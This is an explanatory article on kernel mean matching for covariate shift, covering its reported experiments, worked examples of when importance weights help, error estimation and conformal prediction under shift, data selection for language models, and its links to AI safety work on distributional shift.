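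The paper also tests KMM on gene-expression data. From 102 prostate samples with 12,600 genes each, the authors selected normal tissue for training with probability 0.85 and tumours with probability 0.15. Over 500 draws, KMM was much more accurate than unweighted training and nearly as accurate as training with the true weights. The authors also trained a classifier on one breast cancer data set and tested it on another from a different study. They again report a significant improvement. This is the paper's only test on a shift that the authors did not create. It is probably not pure covariate shift, because different measuring equipment can give different readings for the same tissue.

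The regression error is the squared error divided by the variance of the outputs, so predicting the average test output every time would give an error of about 1. Unweighted training had an error above 1 in seven of the 12 regression comparisons, and KMM did in six. On cpu-small, a data set about computer activity, KMM reduced the error from 9 to 2.0, a large improvement that still left the model less accurate than a constant prediction.

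### The 2009 retest

For the 2009 chapter, the authors repeated the experiments with learners whose settings they had chosen by cross-validation. The results were mixed. On cpu-small, KMM still helped a lot, reducing the error from 0.32 to 0.11. But if the two experiments measure error in the same way, tuning the learner reduced it more than the weights had, since the tuned model without weights had an error of 0.32, compared with 2.0 for the 2006 model with weights.

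On Haberman's data, which record survival after breast cancer surgery, KMM instead raised the error from 0.266 to 0.33 when the training examples were selected on the inputs. The 2006 paper had reported a slight fall, from 0.27 to 0.25. About 26.5% of the patients in the full data set died within five years, so 0.266 is roughly the error of always predicting survival. The unweighted classifier had apparently found little signal, so reweighting could improve little and risked amplifying noise. The training set was also small, with 90 selected examples in the 2006 version compared with 1,488 for cpu-small.

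The authors concluded that KMM helps most, and most consistently, when the learner returns a simpler model than the data call for. The 2006 paper had already hinted at this by suggesting that KMM is useful for smooth functions, like those produced by the rather wide kernels it used.

### A straight line and a cubic

A toy regression in the 2006 paper shows why the model's simplicity matters. The true curve is y = −x + x³, with noise of standard deviation 0.3. The training inputs are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the test inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3.

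If we fit a straight line to the curve and the inputs are normally distributed, the slope of the best line equals the average slope of the curve, which here is −1 + 3E[x²] = −1 + 3(μ² + σ²). This gives −1 + 3(0.25 + 0.25) = +0.5 for the training inputs and −1 + 3(0.09) = −0.73 for the test inputs. With unlimited training data, weighting by the density ratio gives the best line for the test population, while unweighted training still gives a line that slopes the wrong way.

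A cubic model can represent the true curve exactly, so the best cubic is the same for the training and test populations. Weighted and unweighted training both converge to it, so the weights only add variance. The table gives the expected squared error on test data, including the noise variance of 0.09 that no model can remove. The weighted results use the true density ratios as weights, and the figures for the cubic use a large-sample approximation.

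| Model | Without weights | With weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line, unlimited training data | 0.293 | 0.094 |
| Cubic, 100 training points | 0.0935 | 0.0960 |

Weighting increases the cubic's avoidable error by about 70%, from 0.0035 to 0.0060, but this is much smaller than the 0.2 reduction in the line's error. The increase is small here because the density ratio never exceeds 3.7, and 100 training points still have an effective sample size of about 42. With larger density ratios, weighting would increase the cubic's error more.

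In the paper's own trials, with 100 training and 100 test points, KMM gave a better line than either the true ratios or Shimodaira's method for choosing weights. Lam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 points in each sample, and their combined method usually came closer to the slope of −0.73 than KMM did.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, treat the strength of the correction as unknown. They raise the density ratio to several powers between 0 (no weights) and 1 (full weights), fit a model for each, and average the models in proportions chosen from the data. If the model is misspecified, their method does as well in large samples as the best possible average of the candidates. If the model is correct, the average consists almost entirely of the unweighted fit.

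Their analysis also suggests checking how much the fit changes as the power of the weights goes from 0 to 1. If the model is correct, every power leads to the same fit in large samples. So if the fit changes by much more than its sampling error, the model is misspecified (or covariate shift doesn't hold), and the weights make a real difference. If it barely changes, one may as well leave the weights out.

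### Large neural networks

A large neural network can represent almost any relation between x and y, so it is closer to the cubic than to the line, and weights should matter little. More directly, a network that reaches zero loss on every training example also has zero weighted loss, whatever the positive weights are. The weights then don't change which fits minimise the loss, though they may affect which of those fits training finds. Byrd and Lipton found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019) that weights influence a network early in training but that this effect fades as training continues, although some forms of regularisation restore part of it.

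*Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) tested KMM on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Two of the ten classes were made 100 times rarer than the others in the training data, while the test data had equal numbers from each class. The true weight is then 0.8 for a picture from a common class and 80 for one from a rare class. Accuracy was 83.5% without weights, 83.5% with KMM and 83.3% with the true weights. When the two classes were 200 times rarer, KMM and the true weights both raised accuracy by about one percentage point, which is less than the variation between runs. More accurate estimates of the weights would therefore not have helped.

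This experiment changes the class proportions, so it tests target shift rather than covariate shift. The difference probably matters less than it seems, since a picture of clothing nearly determines its label. The experiment also covers only one small network and one data set. The zero-loss argument doesn't directly apply to models that never fit their training data perfectly, such as language models that see most of their training text only once.

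Weights can matter a great deal when they are close enough to zero to remove examples from training. Fang and colleagues gave random wrong labels to 40% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard image data set. KMM applied to the raw data reached 44% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 80% when they instead matched the network's losses on the training data to its losses on 1,000 correctly labelled pictures, and updated the weights throughout training. The choice of quantities to match evidently made a big difference, but this version needs labels from the test distribution, which the original method was designed to do without.

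Weights can help to evaluate a network even if they do nothing for its training. Yu and Szepesvári had in mind someone who wants to rank several trained classifiers for a new population without collecting new labels or retraining. The network's errors on held-out labelled data from the old population, weighted by KMM, give an estimate of its error on the new one. The data must be held out because a network that fits its training labels perfectly has zero training error under any weights.

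## What does kernel mean matching contribute to AI safety?

Estimating a trained model's performance on a new population without new labels is also an open problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. The paper is a research agenda on accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Section 7 covers distributional shift, where a system receives inputs unlike its training data.

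One of its examples is a cleaning robot that has learned to use harsh materials on factory floors and then damages an office with them. Another is a speech recogniser that learned from clean recordings and makes many mistakes on noisy ones, yet is often still highly confident. Overconfidence can defeat the usual safeguards, because nobody flags a wrong medical diagnosis for human review if the classifier reports it with high confidence.

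Amodei and colleagues therefore want a model on a new distribution to perform well often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. They assume plenty of labelled training data but few or no labels from the new distribution, which is also the setting for KMM.

### What the paper cites

Amodei and colleagues describe importance weighting as a way to estimate performance on the new distribution and to retrain the model for it. They don't mention KMM or cite the 2006 paper by Huang and colleagues. For importance weighting, they cite Shimodaira's 2000 paper and *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, the 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. Chapter 8 of that book is the extended account of KMM by Gretton, Smola and colleagues, but Amodei and colleagues cite the book as a whole.

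Two more references, from 2009 and 2013, are papers on detecting changes in time series. Their methods estimate the ratio between the densities of neighbouring stretches of data and flag a change when that ratio moves away from one. The list also includes a 2008 review of kernel methods co-written by Schölkopf and Smola, two of KMM's inventors, but Amodei and colleagues cite it only as an example of very flexible models. So KMM is not part of the agenda, though it is one way to carry out a step the agenda discusses.

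### Three reservations about importance weighting

Amodei and colleagues caution that importance weighting requires good models of both input distributions, can produce estimates with very large variance, and relies on an untestable assumption.

KMM removes the need for two density models because it matches feature means without estimating either distribution. The user still has to choose a kernel and the features it compares. For images or molecules, these features often come from a neural network. If the features omit something that affected both the output and which examples entered the training set, the covariate shift assumption can fail, as it does when the breast-cancer records omit the date of the last screening.

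The variance is harder to deal with. Amodei and colleagues warn that it is very large or even infinite unless the two distributions are close, and distributions can be far apart even when no single feature has moved much. Suppose that k independent features follow bell curves with the same spread in both populations, and that each mean moves by half a standard deviation. The average of β² under the training distribution is then e^(k/4). For 20 features this is 148, so 10,000 training examples have an effective sample size of about 67. For 40 features the average is about 22,000, more than the number of examples. The average is infinite if a feature follows a bell curve in both populations and its variance is at least twice as large in the test population.

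KMM's weight cap reduces this variance but adds bias. Zaytsev and colleagues tested this tradeoff on California housing data, where they could control the overlap between the two samples. KMM limited the error when the shift was moderate. When the samples overlapped little, the capped weights could not reproduce the density ratio, which left some bias.

KMM does not protect against violations of its untestable assumption that the relation between x and y is the same in the training and test populations. In the earlier example with four training points, the model errs 10% of the time at x = 0 and 40% of the time at x = 1, and KMM correctly estimates a test error of 25%. If the relation changes in the test population so that the model errs 80% of the time at x = 1, the true test error is 45%. KMM uses only the inputs, so its weights and its estimate of 25% stay the same. The distance between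 the feature means is still zero and the effective sample size is still 3, so neither of the usual warning signs appears. Amodei and colleagues worry about this kind of silent failure.

They point out that some other assumptions are easier to test. Under target shift, for example, the test inputs must be a mixture of the same per-class distributions as the training inputs, only in different proportions, so unlabelled test inputs can provide evidence against the assumption. Under covariate shift with full support, any distribution of test inputs is possible, so unlabelled inputs cannot provide such evidence.

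### The need for deployment inputs

KMM also needs a sample of inputs from the setting where the model will work, which may not exist before deployment. The developers of the cleaning robot could collect inputs by first sending a camera round an office or running the robot there under supervision. But they can't do this for an office they don't know about yet, and they have to solve for the weights again whenever the inputs change.

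KMM can also miss rare situations. If something happens once in 10,000 inputs, a sample of 1,000 deployment inputs has a 90% chance of containing no example of it. KMM would then give no extra weight to training examples of that situation, even if mistakes there do the most harm. More generally, KMM estimates an average over a population, and a model with low average error can still perform terribly on a small group of inputs.

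### Estimating a model's error on new data

KMM is more useful for recognising bad performance than for preventing it, at least for large neural networks, where reweighting the data often has little effect on training. Amodei and colleagues call the relevant problem unsupervised risk estimation, which means estimating a model's error on a new distribution from unlabelled data drawn from it. The methods they describe mostly rely on assumptions about the errors, for instance that certain errors are independent. Such a method could in principle work on inputs that look nothing like the training data, because it would only need to detect that the error is large. KMM can't do that, because it can only take a weighted average of the errors on old examples.

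Zaytsev and colleagues used environmental data to test how well KMM estimates a model's error in a new setting. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and did not change it afterwards. They then used KMM to weight labelled data from the original setting and estimated the model's error in the new one, with a 95% interval that should contain the true error in about 95% of trials.

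The usual interval treats the labelled observations as independent, as does the analysis by Yu and Szepesvári. But consecutive readings from a weather station resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of independent readings. If ρ(k) is the correlation between readings k steps apart, a long series of n readings is worth about

n / (1 + 2 Σₖ ρ(k))

independent ones. If ρ(k) = 0.8ᵏ, for example, the sum is 4, so 900 readings are worth about 100 and the interval should be three times as wide. This loss comes on top of the loss from unequal weights.

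The relevant correlation is that of the model's loss, which usually fades faster than that of the inputs. Zaytsev and colleagues estimate from the labelled data how smoothly the loss varies with the inputs, and derive the loss's correlation from that. They compared this correction with a more cautious one that uses the correlation of the inputs directly. In each of 250 trials per data set, they fixed the intervals before looking at the outcomes in the new setting. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true error.

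| Data set | New setting | No correction | Correction from the loss | Correction from the inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather | Other stations | 50.4% | 71.2% | 88.4% |
| Ozone | Other stations | 74.4% | 88.4% | 97.6% |
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | Later years | 90.0% | 94.4% | 95.2% |

The correction from the loss works well for fine particles, but on the weather data the interval still misses the true error in more than a quarter of trials. Dependence between readings is probably not the only cause, because the same correction raised coverage from 85.3% to 97.0% in simulations where covariate shift held by construction. Zaytsev and colleagues suggest that covariate shift may not hold exactly for the weather stations, and that the old and new stations may overlap too little. Widening the intervals can mask the resulting bias but doesn't remove it. The cautious correction made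 the intervals about 3.5 times as wide as the uncorrected ones, and they still missed the true error in 11.6% of trials.

Another interval has a proven guarantee, under assumptions that include covariate shift. In the simulations its half-width was 5.1, but the loss always lies between 0 and 1, so the interval gave no information. The practical intervals are much narrower but lack this guarantee, and without labels from the new stations, no one could tell whether their coverage was closer to 95% or to 50%.

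### Prediction sets and abstention

Users can't tell from an average error which predictions to doubt. Conformal prediction, which Amodei and colleagues also cite, gives each input a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The sets should contain the true label at a stated rate, such as 90%. Laghuvarapu and colleagues' method, KMM-CP, uses KMM to keep that rate accurate under covariate shift.

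The method sets aside some labelled examples for calibration and gives each a score that is high when the true label is implausible under the model. It then sets a threshold so that the desired share of these scores is at or below it. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose eight of ten calibration molecules are of a familiar type, with scores up to 0.4, and two are of an unusual type, with scores of 0.6 and 0.9. For 75% coverage, the unweighted threshold is 0.4. If half of the new molecules are of the unusual type, this threshold covers only about 50% of the new molecules. The density ratio gives each familiar molecule a weight of 0.625 and each unusual one a weight of 2.5. The familiar molecules then account for half of the total weight and each unusual one for a quarter, so the threshold rises to 0.6 and the coverage to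 75%. The higher threshold makes the prediction sets larger but doesn't make the model more accurate.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested this on five sets of molecules with known biological effects. In each set, they used the 15% of molecules farthest from the centre as test data. KMM compared molecules using 64 features from the last hidden layer of a neural network, and weights were capped at 30. A selective version used KMM's test weights to choose the half of the test molecules that the calibration data matched best. It then solved for the weights again on that half and made no prediction for the others.

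The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between stated and actual coverage over stated rates from 50% to 90%. The "density estimates" column shows results for CoDrug, an earlier method that estimates the two densities from eight features.

| Data set | No weights | Density estimates | KMM | Selective KMM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMES (mutations) | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
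| Tox21 (toxicity) | 40.9 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins (entry to the brain) | 42.4 | 32.9 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG (heart toxicity) | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV (blocking the virus) | 18.5 | 14.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Average | 24.4 | 14.0 | 11.3 | 6.3 |

The paper's main result is that the selective version reduces the average gap by 55% compared with density estimates. KMM without selection reduces it by only about 19%, so most of the improvement comes from abstaining. The comparison also favours the selective version, because that version makes predictions only for the half of the molecules that are easiest to match.

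Even so, abstaining is a sensible response to poor overlap, and it fits what Amodei and colleagues ask for. Many systems abstain when the model's confidence is low, which doesn't help if the model is confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. KMM-CP instead abstains on inputs that the calibration data represent poorly, whatever the model's confidence, and a chemist or doctor can review those cases. One weakness is that the user sets the minimum share of inputs to keep. If that share is one half, the method keeps at least half of the inputs even when all of them are unfamiliar.

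The results for BBB-Martins show that the stated rate can still be badly wrong. The average gap was 21 points after selection, even though the authors had created the shift by selecting molecules on structure alone. Poor overlap may have caused the gap, or the 64 features may have left out something that mattered. The paper's error bound would not have settled the question. At 95% confidence, one of its terms is about 6.2 divided by the square root of the effective sample size, so reducing that term to 10 percentage points requires an effective sample size of nearly 3,900.

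### Choosing training data for language models

*Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* applies the matching idea to language models. A developer wants to improve a model at a target task, has few examples of that task, and must decide which other data sets to buy. The method computes each data set's average gradient, the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters. It then looks for a weighted sum of these gradients that comes close to the gradient for the target task:

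minimise ½wᵀKw − λcᵀw subject to Σᵢ |wᵢ| ≤ k.

Here Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the gradients of data sets i and j, cᵢ is the inner product of data set i's gradient with the target gradient, and λ and k are settings. As in KMM, the linear term favours data that resemble the target and the quadratic term penalises duplicates. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 1), two identical data sets have gradient (1, 0.1), and a third has gradient (0, 1). The duplicates each have a similarity score of 1.1 and the third scores 1, so a simple ranking would pick both duplicates before the third. Weights of 1, 0 and 0.9 match the target gradient exactly using only one of the duplicates.

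These weights no longer estimate a density ratio. They can be negative, to mark data sets that would harm the target task, and they don't have to average one. Each weight applies to a whole data set instead of a single example. Even if the weights had to be positive, they would not estimate a density ratio, because very different data sets can have the same average gradient. Unlike the original KMM, the method also needs target examples with answers or rewards, because it uses them to compute the target gradient.

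The gains are mostly small. On a test of instruction following, adding the matching step to a simpler ranking raised the best scores of four models by between 0.4 and 2.0 points. The ranking came from a model with 1 billion parameters, so the method takes little compute even for the largest model, which had 70 billion. On a knowledge test in Danish, the best result with matching was 46.24, against 46.15 for data sets chosen at random. The advantage disappeared when the target task made up only a tenth of each training batch. These tests measure general abilities, so they don't show whether the method would help to choose data that make a model safer.

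### Distribution shift in recent safety research

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, survey the links between the two fields. They cite neither the 2006 paper on KMM nor the 2009 chapter. They call covariate shift "individual selection bias" and link it to wider access to AI research, because importance weights could help pick a small training set that represents a large one. Cheaper training would let more researchers examine advanced systems for safety problems. This connection is much less direct than the one in the 2016 agenda.

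The distance that KMM minimises, called maximum mean discrepancy, features more prominently in the survey. Many methods train a network so that its features have nearly the same distribution in every environment, and use this distance to measure the remaining difference. These methods change the features instead of reweighting the examples.

In discussing how to align AI systems with human intentions, Liu and colleagues emphasize spurious correlations most. In one of their examples, a driving agent trains where traffic jams happen only by day, learns to associate jams with daylight, and then fails to anticipate them at night. KMM could not correct this, because the training data contain no night-time jams to reweight. If the data contained a few, KMM could use a sample of night-time inputs to give them more weight, though this might barely change a large network.
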